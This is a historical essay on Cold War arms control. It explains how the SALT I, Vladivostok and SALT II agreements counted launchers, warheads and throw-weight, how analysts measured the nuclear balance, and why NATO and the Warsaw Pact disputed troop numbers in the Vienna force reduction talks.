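In 1974 the Soviet Union began replacing SS-11s with a new missile, the SS-19, which was over 60 per cent larger by volume, and the silo rule could not prevent this. Even on the loosest reading, which let a silo grow by 15 per cent in both depth and diameter, the rule allowed its volume to grow by only 52 per cent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52). The rest of the missile's growth presumably came from filling the silo more tightly, which no rule prohibited.

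The Soviet launcher count stayed the same while the missiles in those launchers became much more powerful. American intelligence estimated that the SS-19 had about twice the throw-weight of the SS-11. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, said the new Soviet missiles had three or four times the throw-weight of the ones they replaced. The SS-19 could also carry six MIRVs, a technology the Soviet Union had first tested successfully only in August 1973.

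At a White House meeting in September 1974, Kissinger saw some benefit in the new deployments because the Soviet Union had to modify its silos to take the SS-19, and satellites could detect the work. Schlesinger answered that "while the modifications may be an intelligence advantage, they are a strategic disadvantage". Each side could verify the other's launchers, but the number of launchers did not reflect the danger they posed.

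Critics had some grounds for saying that the SS-19 violated the spirit of the agreement, but their argument relied on an American definition that the Soviet side had openly declined to accept. The agreement also expressly allowed both sides to modernize and replace their missiles.

### Equal totals

The Senate objected to the unequal launcher numbers well before the SS-19 appeared. Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, proposed an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement. The amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972.

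Michael Krepon's *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) collects Jackson's inconsistent explanations of what he meant by equality. In early August he wanted equal numbers of land-based and sea-based missiles. A week later he wanted equal launchers "taking into account" throw-weight, and in September he included bombers. The United States was about 640 behind on missile launchers alone, but only 200 behind when bombers were added, with 2,300 to the Soviet Union's 2,500, according to the 1974 fact sheet. A State Department record shows that Jackson had also complained of a four-to-one Soviet lead in missile payload, early in a long argument over which measure showed the true balance.

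Officials in Washington agreed that the next treaty should set an equal aggregate limit on ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, but found it harder to agree on the number. Kissinger's interagency panel considered 2,200, roughly the American level; 2,500, the Soviet level; and a deep cut to about 1,500. Moscow would accept 2,500 most easily, but Kissinger was not sure that Congress would pay to build up to it. He also doubted that the Soviet Union would come down to 2,200 on its own. In May 1973 the American delegation was instructed to seek 2,350.

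Officials also argued about how freely each side could choose the mix of launchers within its total. The 1973 instructions allowed partial freedom to mix, under which a party could replace ICBMs with submarine missiles or bombers, but not the reverse. This suited American plans to move missiles to sea, where they were harder to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department wanted full freedom to mix, with replacement allowed in both directions. They also wanted an equal right to heavy missiles, which the United States did not have. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, much preferred equal totals, even at 2,500, to any agreement that gave the Soviet Union more launchers. Kissinger complained to Nixon that the Pentagon was "digging in on almost everything".

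By October 1974 Brezhnev was offering a ceiling of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, the difference compensating for British and French submarines. Kissinger told the new president, Gerald Ford, that the extra 200 launchers would give the Soviet Union no meaningful strategic advantage. The American programme came to only 1,976: 1,000 ICBMs, 496 Poseidon and 240 Trident submarine missiles, and 240 B-1 bombers. But Kissinger advised Ford to insist on equality, because voters and Congress would react badly to a lower number. The United States was therefore bargaining for the right to 424 delivery vehicles it had no plans to build.

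Ford and Brezhnev settled on equal numbers at Vladivostok in November 1974. The State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, the agreed record of the meeting, limits each side to 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. The ceilings were close to what each side already had or planned. The Soviet Union would have to give up about 100 delivery vehicles and the United States none, although the United States would have to cut its planned 1,450 MIRVed missiles by about a tenth.

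Each side could choose its own combination, but neither could build new silos, so in practice the freedom to mix was again partial. The United States could replace silos with submarine tubes but could not replace bombers with silos, so it could not match the larger Soviet ICBM force launcher for launcher. Schlesinger regretted that the accord did not limit throw-weight, but he supported it because it left the United States free to build a bigger missile of its own.

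### Four ceilings, one inside another

Turning the Vladivostok figures into a treaty took nearly five more years. Much of the delay came from a dispute over cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that carry a warhead. The Vladivostok record counted each long-range missile on a bomber as a separate delivery vehicle. The Americans, who were well ahead in cruise missiles, maintained that this rule applied only to ballistic missiles. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, objected that their reading would give the United States "11,000 free warheads".

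President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It kept 2,400 as the initial ceiling and lowered it to 2,250 from 1981. Inside this aggregate were three sublimits, each within the last:

| Ceiling on | Limit | Room left once a side has filled the smaller ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| All delivery vehicles | 2,250 | 930 single-warhead missiles or ordinary heavy bombers |
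| MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 120 such bombers |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 380 on submarines |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | not applicable |

The right-hand column is easiest to follow from the bottom. A side that builds all 820 MIRVed ICBMs can add 380 MIRVed submarine missiles before it reaches the 1,200 limit, then equip 120 bombers with cruise missiles before it reaches the 1,320 limit. That leaves 930 places for everything else.

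A side that built fewer MIRVed ICBMs could have more of other MIRVed missiles or cruise-missile bombers instead. If the United States kept its 550 Minuteman III ICBMs and 496 Poseidon missiles, a total of 1,046 MIRVed missiles, it could add either 154 more MIRVed missiles and 120 cruise-missile bombers, or 274 bombers and no more missiles. But neither side could use spare places in the outer ceilings to exceed 820 MIRVed ICBMs. The London treaty of 1930 had protected its ceiling on heavy cruisers in a similar way. SALT II's sublimits steered both sides away from MIRVed ICBMs, the weapons that each most feared in a surprise attack.

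The treaty settled the cruise missile dispute by counting a bomber with long-range cruise missiles (those with a range of more than 600 kilometres) as one delivery vehicle, however many it carried. To prevent abuse of this rule, the treaty limited each side to an average of 28 such missiles per bomber, and existing types of bomber to 20. This was a large Soviet concession, because under the Soviet reading of the Vladivostok record, 120 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each would have used up the whole ceiling of 2,400.

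### Counting by type

The sublimits required each side to tell whether a missile in a closed silo was MIRVed or carried a single warhead. The Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 all came in both versions. SALT II therefore counted missiles by type, under rules set out in the State Department's text of the treaty with its agreed statements (1979). If either side had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, including those that carried only one. Likewise, once a launcher had contained or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type counted as MIRVed.

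Like any type rule, this rule could overstate a force, but it could not easily understate one, because a government would have to deploy MIRVs it had never tested. The Soviet negotiators did not want single-warhead SS-18s to count as MIRVed. American officials worried that a badly worded rule would cover the Minuteman II, a single-warhead missile, and force them to give up some of their Minuteman IIIs. The treaty named the MIRVed types on each side and left out Minuteman II. It also counted every ICBM launcher in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRVed. Any silo that a party later built or substantially altered had to show from the outside which kind of missile it held.

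SALT II did not limit the total number of warheads, but it did limit the number on each missile. No existing type of ICBM could carry more than the largest number anyone had tested on it by 1 May 1979:

| ICBM | Most warheads allowed |
|---|---|
| SS-18 | 10 |
| SS-19 | 6 |
| SS-17 | 4 |
| Minuteman III | 3 |

Minuteman III was an exception, because the Americans promised to keep it at the three warheads it carried, though they had tested it with seven. Each side could also introduce one new type of light ICBM, with up to ten warheads. Submarine missiles could carry up to fourteen.

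The drafters foresaw how a government might prepare to exceed these caps. The bus on a MIRVed missile manoeuvres before releasing each warhead, so engineers could rehearse fourteen releases while dropping only ten warheads. The treaty therefore counted the manoeuvres in a test, whether or not the bus released anything. It also barred both sides from fitting existing types of MIRVed ICBM with lighter reentry vehicles than those already tested, because lighter vehicles would have made room for more warheads.

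### Where light ended and heavy began

SALT II finally defined a heavy missile as any ICBM with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM in service when the treaty was signed. That missile was the SS-19, with a throw-weight of 6,000 to 7,000 pounds. The Americans had wanted to set the limit near the size of the SS-11, but the SS-19, which exceeded that size, became the new limit. The treaty used throw-weight here only to sort missiles into two classes, so nobody had to add it up across a whole force.

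The treaty also replaced the vague rule on silo dimensions with a limit on volume. A party could increase a silo's volume by up to 32 per cent by changing its depth, diameter or both. The figure probably comes from the old rule, because widening a silo by 15 per cent without deepening it adds about 32 per cent to its volume (1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.32).

Neither side could build new silos or convert light ones to hold heavy missiles. The Soviet Union therefore kept its 308 heavy missiles, by now SS-18s, and the United States could have none. The Joint Chiefs had objected to this same inequality in 1973.

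The caps and sublimits together determine how many ICBM warheads the Soviet Union could have deployed on its existing types of MIRVed missile. It would fill 308 of its 820 places with SS-18s and the other 512 with SS-19s:

308 × 10 + 512 × 6 = 3,080 + 3,072 = 6,152 warheads

That is almost six for each of the 1,054 American ICBM launchers. The new light missile could have raised the total further. If the Soviet Union had put a ten-warhead version in the 512 places instead, it would have had 8,200 warheads. The United States could also have reached 8,200 by replacing all its Minuteman IIIs and filling its remaining places with a new missile of its own.

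### The argument over ratification

The treaty's critics took these numbers as evidence that a ceiling on launchers had not addressed the problem. According to the Defense Department's history, they argued that SALT had left both sides free to modernize and so had pushed competition towards MIRVs, which give an advantage to whichever side strikes first.

The Heritage Foundation's paper added that the country had heard the same case for SALT I. In 1972 Melvin Laird, then defense secretary, told senators that the agreement "applied brakes" to Soviet missile deployments. Two years later the Soviet Union began deploying a new generation of ICBMs, most of them with MIRVs. Critics also disliked that SALT II did not count the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber that could perhaps reach the United States. In return for the exclusion, the Soviet Union promised in writing not to raise production above 30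 a year. A protocol temporarily barred both sides from deploying long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea, and the United States had the better cruise missile technology.

Christman, an army officer who had served on the National Security Council staff, defended the treaty on most of these points. He argued that large payloads mattered less than they once had, because Soviet missiles were now accurate enough to destroy silos without especially large warheads, and because the cap kept the SS-18 from carrying more than ten warheads. By some estimates, the missile had room for as many as 40, so without the cap, 308 missiles could in theory have carried 12,320 warheads instead of 3,080. The United States would probably not have built heavy missiles even if the treaty had let it, and its new light missile could also carry ten warheads.

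He also stressed that SALT II, unlike the first agreement, covered bombers, set equal totals, limited MIRVed missiles and required the Soviet Union to dismantle weapons in service. It left every major American programme intact, including the MX, a large new ICBM. Limiting accuracy would have done more to protect silos, but satellites could not observe the inside of a guidance system. By his account, monitoring could support limits only on obvious features such as a missile's size, weight, number of stages and type of fuel.

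Christman's argument is a good answer to the charge that the treaty was unequal, but a weaker one to the charge that it left American silos exposed, since its first step is that Soviet missiles could already destroy them. He admitted it was unfortunate that the negotiators had not dealt with this problem better, but thought it had probably been too late for arms control to solve it. The treaty allowed the other remedy, which was to build missiles that were harder to hit. He also conceded that the Soviet monopoly on heavy missiles would matter more if later treaties made deep cuts.

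The Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter asked it to delay the vote in January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. According to the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the official treaty history, both governments then said they would observe the unratified treaty as long as the other did. President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking that commitment, and in May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base decisions about its forces on SALT limits.

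## 1972–1976: Rival measures of the nuclear balance

While the SALT negotiators counted launchers, officials in Washington disagreed about how much a launcher was worth. In the mid-1960s the question hardly mattered, because the United States led by a wide margin in every simple measure of nuclear strength. Ten years later, which country led depended on the measure used. The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976), a secret report that the agency later declassified, compares the two forces from 1965 onwards by each measure that analysts commonly used.

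The agency sorted these measures into three classes. A static measure totals one characteristic of a whole force, such as its number of weapons or their combined yield (explosive power). A dynamic measure estimates the result of a war, such as how many silos would survive a surprise attack or how many people would die. A quasi-dynamic measure scores each weapon by what it could do to a standard target, such as a silo of a given strength, and adds up the scores without considering how many such targets the enemy has.

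| Measure | What it adds up | Leader in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | USSR |
| Warheads | Separately targetable weapons, with or without those on bombers | US |
| Equivalent megatonnage | Yield, adjusted for the area it destroys | USSR |
| Missile throw-weight | Payload of all missiles | USSR |
| Throw-weight and bomber payload | Payload of missiles and bombers | Roughly equal |
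| K factor | Yield and accuracy of missile warheads | US |
| Lethal area | Area exposed to a blast of 15 pounds per square inch | USSR |
| Counterforce index | Silos that ICBMs could expect to destroy | US |

The CIA's total of delivery vehicles included silos under conversion and submarines in the shipyard, but the other totals in the same table covered only weapons ready for use.

### From megatons to the K factor

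The number of warheads limits how many targets a force can attack. It does not show how much damage each would suffer, since a small warhead and a very large one each count as one. Adding up megatons overstates the destructive power of large warheads. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area destroyed grows with the yield to the power 2/3, and an eightfold increase in yield destroys only four times the area.

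Equivalent megatonnage corrects for this by comparing each warhead with a one-megaton warhead:

- below one megaton, equivalent megatons = yield^(2/3)
- above one megaton, equivalent megatons = yield^(1/2)

The lower exponent for large warheads accounts for the blast they waste on the thinly built land around a city. A 4-megaton warhead scores 2. Eight 0.125-megaton warheads also score 2 in total, although their combined yield is only 1 megaton.

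Analysts had used this measure since the 1960s to judge whether American forces could deter an attack by threatening Soviet cities. But its formula was based on the best way to attack American cities, and the CIA noted that basing it on Soviet cities would have given different values.

Neither formula is much use for judging an attack on a missile silo, which can survive a large explosion unless it is very close. Accuracy therefore matters more. Analysts express it as the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of a circle around the target within which half of all working warheads should fall. The K factor combines this with yield:

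K = yield^(2/3) ÷ CEP²

Yield is in megatons and CEP in nautical miles. A one-megaton warhead with a CEP of 0.4 nautical miles has a K factor of 1 ÷ 0.16, or 6.25. Doubling the yield raises this to 9.9, while halving the CEP raises it to 25. Reaching 25 by increasing yield alone would require 8 megatons.

The agency adjusted the formula so that small or very accurate weapons would not dominate the total. It raised yields below 0.2 megatons to the power 0.8 instead of 2/3, which lowers their score, and capped every warhead at 148 units. A one-megaton warhead reaches that cap at a CEP of about 150 metres, and better guidance beyond that point does not raise its score. A cap is reasonable because a silo can be destroyed only once, but someone still had to choose the number. American admirals had the same difficulty in 1929 when they tried to assign a value to a six-inch gun.

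Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* gave figures for two missiles that show how much the choice of measure matters. The Soviet SS-9 carried 25 megatons and could come within half a mile of its target. The three warheads on a Minuteman III had 0.6 megatons between them and could come within a quarter of a mile. If these distances are CEPs in nautical miles, the two missiles compare as follows:

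| | One SS-9 | One Minuteman III |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 1 | 3 |
| Megatons | 25 | 0.6 |
| Equivalent megatons | 5 | 1.03 |
| K factor | 34 | 16 |

The SS-9 led Minuteman III by more than forty to one in megatons, but only by about five to one in equivalent megatons and two to one in K factor. The United States was already planning to improve Minuteman III's accuracy. Halving its error would have raised its K factor to 66, almost twice that of the SS-9, without changing anything a satellite could see.

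Paul Doty, a Harvard professor, told Time that American hawks argued throw-weight and doves argued warheads. Both could cite correct figures.

### What a bomber's payload is worth

The Soviet Union had held a wide lead in missile throw-weight since the late 1960s. When the CIA added the weapons carried by bombers, it found that the two sides had been roughly equal since the early 1970s. Judging by the totals in the National Security Council's 1974 fact sheet, the United States had about 590 bombers and the Soviet Union had 150.

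The agency assumed that each later-model B-52 would carry four bombs and six short-range missiles, together weighing 10,272 kilograms. A hundred such aircraft would carry about a million kilograms, as much as Lowenthal later counted for the entire American ICBM force.

But a bomber has no throw-weight in the sense that a missile does, and the agency acknowledged that analysts had proposed various ways of calculating an equivalent. It used the simplest, the total weight of everything the aircraft would carry to its target. For a missile launched from a bomber, this included the engine and fuel, whereas throw-weight excludes the rocket that launches a ballistic missile. A Soviet Bear bomber with one very large missile was therefore counted at 11,364 kilograms, more than a B-52 with ten weapons.

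Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense who had helped negotiate SALT I, converted bomber weapons into equivalent missiles by explosive power instead of weight in *Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente*, his article in the January 1976 issue of Foreign Affairs. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), a record of congressional hearings, reprints it in full. A short-range missile from a B-52 had about the same yield as one Minuteman III warhead, so Nitze counted three of these missiles as one Minuteman III and each bomb as one single-warhead Minuteman II. By this method a B-52 counted as 10,000 pounds, less than half of the 22,600 pounds that the CIA's loading implies for the later models.

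There were also reasons to leave bombers out altogether. They take hours to arrive, which makes them poor weapons for destroying missiles in their silos, and when air defences shoot one down, every weapon aboard is lost. Someone worried about a surprise attack on silos could reasonably count only missiles, but leaving out bombers would understate how much damage the United States could do in retaliation.

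### Schlesinger, Kissinger and the meaning of equality

American officials said they wanted "essential equivalence" with the Soviet Union, but they meant different things by it. According to the Defense Department's history, Schlesinger meant rough equality in throw-weight. Nitze wrote that the SALT delegation had meant equality in overall capability, which allowed each side to lead in some respects and trail in others. Soviet negotiators rejected the phrase and asked for "equal security taking into account geographic and other considerations". They pointed out that the United States had friends across both oceans, while the Soviet Union had China on one side and Europe on the other. Nitze concluded that they wanted forces superior to those of the United States, Britain, France and China combined.

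Even officials who agreed to measure throw-weight had to decide where to set a common ceiling. In 1972 Kissinger's interagency panel considered the Soviet level, the American level and a level between them. Kissinger thought the Soviet level would be easy to negotiate but of doubtful strategic value. The American level would have forced the Soviet Union to give up the SS-9 and its successor. The intermediate level would have cut some Soviet missiles while leaving the United States room to build larger ones.

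Kissinger acknowledged the Soviet advantage. He told Nixon that it would become a real threat to Minuteman once the Soviet Union had MIRVs, and in a memoir passage published in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, he wrote that the Soviet Union had achieved superiority in throw-weight by 1973. But he and his staff paid more attention to what Moscow might accept, so they drafted proposals based on launchers, MIRVed ICBMs and total warheads. Schlesinger thought these units did not measure the source of the danger.

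Over breakfast at the Pentagon in August 1974, Kissinger asked Schlesinger whether the United States could let the Soviet Union have more launchers in return for an American lead in MIRVed ones. Schlesinger replied that MIRVs were "a lot of crap" if the missiles carrying them lacked accuracy and throw-weight. The Poseidon submarine missile had plenty of warheads, but they were too weak and inaccurate to destroy a silo. Kissinger's trade would have given the United States a lead in MIRVed launchers without addressing Schlesinger's concern about accuracy and throw-weight.

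A ceiling on throw-weight, Schlesinger's preferred unit, could have restrained the missiles of the 1970s, but it would have protected silos less and less as guidance improved. Pentagon officials had already told the panel in 1972 that no agreement could protect Minuteman unless it limited accuracy, because better guidance would eventually remove the need for large warheads and then for large missiles. The K factor leads to the same conclusion.

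Not everyone in the armed services shared the Pentagon leadership's alarm. The Joint Chiefs considered a Soviet first strike on Minuteman missiles extremely unlikely, and the Air Force, which operated them, thought fears for their survival were greatly exaggerated.

### Nitze's calculation and his critics

*Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, an article in Daedalus, counted the difference in throw-weight among the issues the Vladivostok agreement had resolved. Nitze thought Vladivostok had left the most important issue open. The agreement set equal limits on MIRVed missiles, but an SS-19 had three times the throw-weight of a Minuteman III, and an SS-18 had seven times as much. He expected the Soviet Union to end up with at least three times the American throw-weight in missiles, and twice as much with bombers included, unless the United States added to its plans.

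To show what this extra payload could do, Nitze estimated the throw-weight needed to attack 1,000 American silos. An attacker would send two one-megaton warheads to each silo, or 2,000 in all. Each warhead took up about 2,000 pounds of throw-weight, so the attack would use 4 million pounds. He calculated that it would destroy 92 per cent of the silos. Under the Vladivostok ceilings the Soviet Union could have up to 11.6 million pounds on MIRVed missiles, though he thought less than 10 million was more likely. Either way, it would have more than half left after the attack.

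This estimate depended on the Soviet Union achieving an average CEP of an eighth of a nautical mile, which would give a working warhead an 85 per cent chance of destroying the silo it was aimed at. If the CEP were twice as large, each warhead's K factor would fall from 64 to 16. On the usual assumption about how warheads scatter around a target, the chance of destroying the silo would then fall to about 38 per cent, and the same 4 million pounds would do far less damage.

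Nitze agreed that throw-weight was only a partial measure of two forces before a war. His main argument concerned the forces left after a Soviet attack on American forces and an American counterattack on Soviet ones. He reasoned that almost all the remaining targets would then be soft, such as cities and factories, so accuracy would matter much less. The surviving throw-weight would show how much damage each side could still do.

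T. K. Jones, who had been Nitze's technical adviser on the SALT delegation, calculated these surviving forces for each year from 1960 to the mid-1980s. He found that the two sides had equal throw-weight in 1968 before any attack, but that the United States would still have come out well ahead after a Soviet strike in 1970. From 1973 the Soviet Union would have come out ahead. From 1976 it could have increased its ratio of advantage by striking first. Nitze considered this the most dangerous change because it gave the Soviet Union a military reason to start the exchange.

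A group of arms control specialists at Stanford objected to using throw-weight as an index. They pointed to the large payload of American bombers and noted that the United States could load them differently or increase the throw-weight of its ICBMs. In a letter that the Joint Committee on Defense Production also printed, Nitze replied that Jones had included the bombers and that the group had considered only the balance before an attack. He added that a more elaborate index, which accounted for the number, yield and accuracy of warheads, showed the same trend.

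Jan Lodal, who had worked on SALT for Kissinger, answered Nitze in the April 1976 issue of Foreign Affairs with *Assuring Strategic Stability: An Alternative View*. They disagreed about how much a large difference in throw-weight mattered. The CIA referred its readers to both articles and summarized the case against concerns like Nitze's as the view that, beyond a certain level, a country needs no more throw-weight to destroy its targets.

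On that view, the ratio of surviving forces matters less than the amount the weaker side has left. The United States kept about half of its missile submarines at sea. If half of its 496 planned Poseidon missiles, each with ten warheads, were out of reach, about 2,480 warheads would survive an attack that destroyed every silo and bomber. National Security Council analysts had similarly argued in 1972 that the submarines would keep the balance stable even if Minuteman became vulnerable.

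Nitze accepted that a large surviving force would help to deter an attack even at an unfavourable ratio. But he doubted that a president would use it, because the weapons best suited to attacking Soviet missiles would be gone and an attack on Soviet cities would invite the destruction of American ones. The Stanford group cited an estimate that the first Soviet strike alone would kill 20 million Americans. Nitze answered that, on the same assumptions, an attack on both forces and cities would kill at least 110 million, so a president who retaliated would be risking another 90 million lives. By this point the argument was less about missiles than about how an American president would behave after a nuclear attack, and whether Soviet leaders would risk their country on a guess about it.

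In July 1976 Nitze put his case to Jimmy Carter, then the Democratic candidate for president, at Carter's mother's home in Georgia. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes the meeting. According to Cyrus Vance, another adviser, everyone there agreed that the two forces were roughly equivalent at the time but disagreed about the trend. Nitze cited a study which found that by the mid-1980s American retaliation would kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population. Vance, Harold Brown and others objected that he was presenting a worst case based on questionable assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting.

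### Why the better measures made poor treaty units

Each step from counting weapons towards predicting how a war would go requires more information that the other side keeps secret. A launcher count needs only a list of launchers. Equivalent megatonnage requires the yield of every warhead, the K factor also requires each warhead's accuracy, and the counterforce index also requires the strength of the silos. The CIA assumed that silos could withstand 1,000 pounds per square inch, although it believed that most Soviet silos were weaker. Nitze used 1,500 for American silos.

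Small errors in these estimates can have large effects. The CIA's index counted a type of warhead only if one or two of them had at least an even chance of destroying a silo, which meant that each needed at least about a 29.3 per cent chance on its own. A hundred warheads with a 29 per cent chance therefore scored nothing, while a hundred with a 30 per cent chance scored 25.5 silos. If a treaty had set its limit in this unit, a slight upward revision to the estimated accuracy of a country's warheads could have put that country over the limit.

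Dynamic measures also require assumptions about who strikes first, how many bombers are on alert and which targets each side chooses. They must allow for fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys another arriving nearby. The CIA described these measures but published no results for them, because analysts' estimates had changed so much since 1965 that it could not apply one method to the whole period. Nitze did not publish all of Jones's assumptions, some of which relied on secret data. His American readers had to take the unpublished assumptions on trust, and Soviet negotiators were unlikely to do the same.

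Throw-weight was a compromise between what negotiators could count and what they feared. Nitze admitted that it was harder to check than the number of silos, but pointed out that the throw-weight of the missiles in those silos could vary by a factor of ten. He argued that even if monitors misjudged it by 20 per cent, a limit on throw-weight would mean far more than any limit so far. Yet the limits he suggested for a future agreement were on numbers of missiles, with perhaps 50 SS-18s and no more than 500 of the SS-17 and SS-19 class. He calculated that these sublimits would reduce the Soviet lead in missile throw-weight to one and a half to one.

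## 1973–1989: Counting soldiers in the Vienna force reduction talks

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, spent over fifteen years trying to limit the number of soldiers in Central Europe and never agreed on how many there were, even though soldiers seem easier to count than throw-weight, which has to be calculated. Their talks opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973. NATO called them the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction (MBFR) talks. Bowman (1985) explains in *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* that the official title left out "balanced" because the East objected to the implication that it would have to cut more.

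The talks covered West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on one side, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. A treaty would have bound these seven countries and the four other participants with troops there: the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union. Eight more allies attended. France kept troops in West Germany but did not take part. The area included no Soviet territory, so Soviet troops who left it might be only 600 kilometres from the border between the two Germanies, while American troops would return across the Atlantic.

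Both sides had political reasons for attending. In 1971 the Senate voted 61 to 36 against Senator Mike Mansfield's proposal to withdraw 150,000 American troops from Europe. The talks let the Nixon administration argue that it shouldn't withdraw troops without getting Soviet withdrawals in exchange. The Soviet Union wanted a conference that would recognize Europe's post-war borders, and it agreed to discuss troops in return.

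### Why negotiators chose soldiers

NATO proposed a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops for each alliance, and later one of about 900,000 ground and air troops combined. According to Brady's *Negotiating European Security* (1981), NATO wanted the United States to begin by withdrawing 29,000 men, who would leave their equipment behind, and the Soviet Union to begin by withdrawing a tank army of 68,000 men with its 1,700 tanks. Each withdrawal came to about 15 per cent of that country's ground troops in the area.

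Counting manpower suited an administration that was trying to stop the Senate from withdrawing troops. James Linam, an air force officer who had served on the American delegation, thought manpower was the wrong unit, but he gives two practical reasons for the choice in the Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* (1986). A manpower ceiling was easy to specify, and soldiers are more alike than tanks or aircraft. Counting only soldiers also let the United States keep its heavy equipment in Germany for reinforcements to use. American intelligence agencies argued strenuously against the choice because they considered manpower the hardest thing to monitor. They lost the argument, and the CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* calls manpower the principal "currency" of the negotiations.

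The Pact maintained that the two sides were already equal. It proposed that each cut its forces by about 17 per cent, including air and nuclear forces and equipment as well as ground troops. In 1973 NATO put the Pact's ground troops at 925,000 and its own at 777,000. On those figures, a 17 per cent cut would have left the Pact with 768,000 and NATO with 645,000, so the Pact would have kept most of its lead. NATO's common ceiling would have removed the lead by cutting 225,000 Pact troops and 77,000 NATO troops.

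The Pact also wanted a separate ceiling for each country. NATO wanted a single ceiling for each alliance, with sublimits only on American and Soviet troops, so that if one ally reduced its army, another could make up the difference. West Germany, which already supplied nearly half of NATO's troops in the area, was the ally best able to do so. Christoph Bluth, a professor of international studies who worked from East German military archives, finds that the Pact wanted to constrain West German forces while preserving its own advantages.

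In 1979 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, suggested that no country should supply more than half of its alliance's troops. The Pact proposed a similar rule the next year. Under an alliance ceiling of 900,000, the rule would have limited West Germany to 450,000 troops, but it would also have set the same limit for the Soviet Union, which had about 520,000 in the area by the CIA's 1973 estimate.

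### Two counts of the same forces

The Pact gave no figures of its own until June 1976. NATO updated its estimates that December, and the two sets of figures for 1 January 1976 were far apart:

| Warsaw Pact troops in the area | Pact's figure | NATO's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 805,000 | 962,000 | 157,000 |
| Air force troops | 182,300 | 200,000 | 17,700 |
| Both together | 987,300 | 1,162,000 | 174,700 |

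An outside estimate was closer to NATO's. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London had put the Pact's ground troops at about 925,000, according to The Press' *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned* (1976).

Some of the gap probably came from different counting rules. Brady explains that NATO counted everyone who wore an army uniform, while the Pact counted everyone who did a job that normally belonged to ground forces. A conscript who spent his service building roads would count under NATO's rule but perhaps not under the Pact's. About 80,000 of the missing men were Polish, and the Pact said they did not belong in a count of active combat forces.

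American analysts had met a similar problem in December 1973. *Revised CIA/DIA Estimates of Warsaw Pact Manpower in the NATO Guidelines Area* (1973), a memorandum by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, had to divide Polish and Czechoslovak air defence troops between ground and air forces, although these troops belonged to separate commands. When the analysts sorted all personnel by function instead, the Pact's ground total fell from 927,000 to 886,000, but the overall total did not change.

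The analysts also left out border guards and internal security troops, some of whom had tanks. These forces numbered 120,000 to 175,000, roughly the number of troops in dispute.

Understrength Pact units could explain more of the gap. *MBFR Options* (Hill 1983), an interagency paper for the White House, states that American intelligence had "no direct means of counting men". Analysts identified the Pact's units and estimated the number of men in each kind. If the Pact left posts empty, these estimates would be too high. To account for the whole gap in ground troops, units would have needed to average 16 per cent fewer men than NATO assumed.

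Western estimates could also simply be wrong. The 1973 memorandum raised the Pact's total from 1,040,000 to 1,130,000, only a month after NATO had presented its first figures in Vienna. Nearly all of the increase was in air and air defence forces, which went from 112,000 to 202,000, partly because the analysts had underestimated the number of support staff. The Pact later declared 182,300, close to West Germany's 1973 estimate of 180,000. The Pact's figure for airmen, at least, looks more accurate than the Americans' original 112,000.

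The CIA and DIA expected their new totals to be within 15 per cent of the truth for East European forces and 10 per cent for Soviet ones. Subtracting the full margin from both leaves about 986,000 men, almost exactly what the Pact declared in 1976. But to account for the Pact's figure, both estimates would have had to be too high by the full margin, and by 1976 NATO's total for the Pact was higher still.

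These margins suggest different explanations for different armies. The missing 80,000 Poles were 29 per cent of the 280,000 troops the agencies had counted in Poland's forces, so a difference in definition is more likely than a miscount. About 50,000 of the missing men were Soviet. An estimating error could just about explain that gap, which was roughly a tenth of the Soviet total. Definitions probably mattered less for the Soviet forces, because those in the area included few of the ministries, academies and other support bodies that made national armies hard to count. Bowman considered the Soviet part of the gap the most worrying, since 50,000 men could fill more than four Soviet divisions.

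NATO's members did not always agree on their own estimate either. An undated instruction in the CIA's files told American delegates to register a formal reservation if a NATO conference voted for totals much higher than those agreed in June.

### Why the gap blocked a treaty

Under a common ceiling, the size of each side's cut depends on where it starts:

cut = starting number − ceiling

With a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops, the figures from 1976 gave:

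| | Starting number | Required cut |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact, by NATO's estimate | 962,000 | 262,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, by its own figure | 805,000 | 105,000 |
| NATO | 791,000 | 91,000 |

Each soldier in dispute widened the disagreement over the Pact's required cut by one, and changing the ceiling would not have narrowed it. If the Pact had cut 105,000 men and NATO's estimate was right, the Pact would still have had 857,000. If it had cut 262,000 and its own figure was right, it would have had only 543,000, far fewer than NATO.

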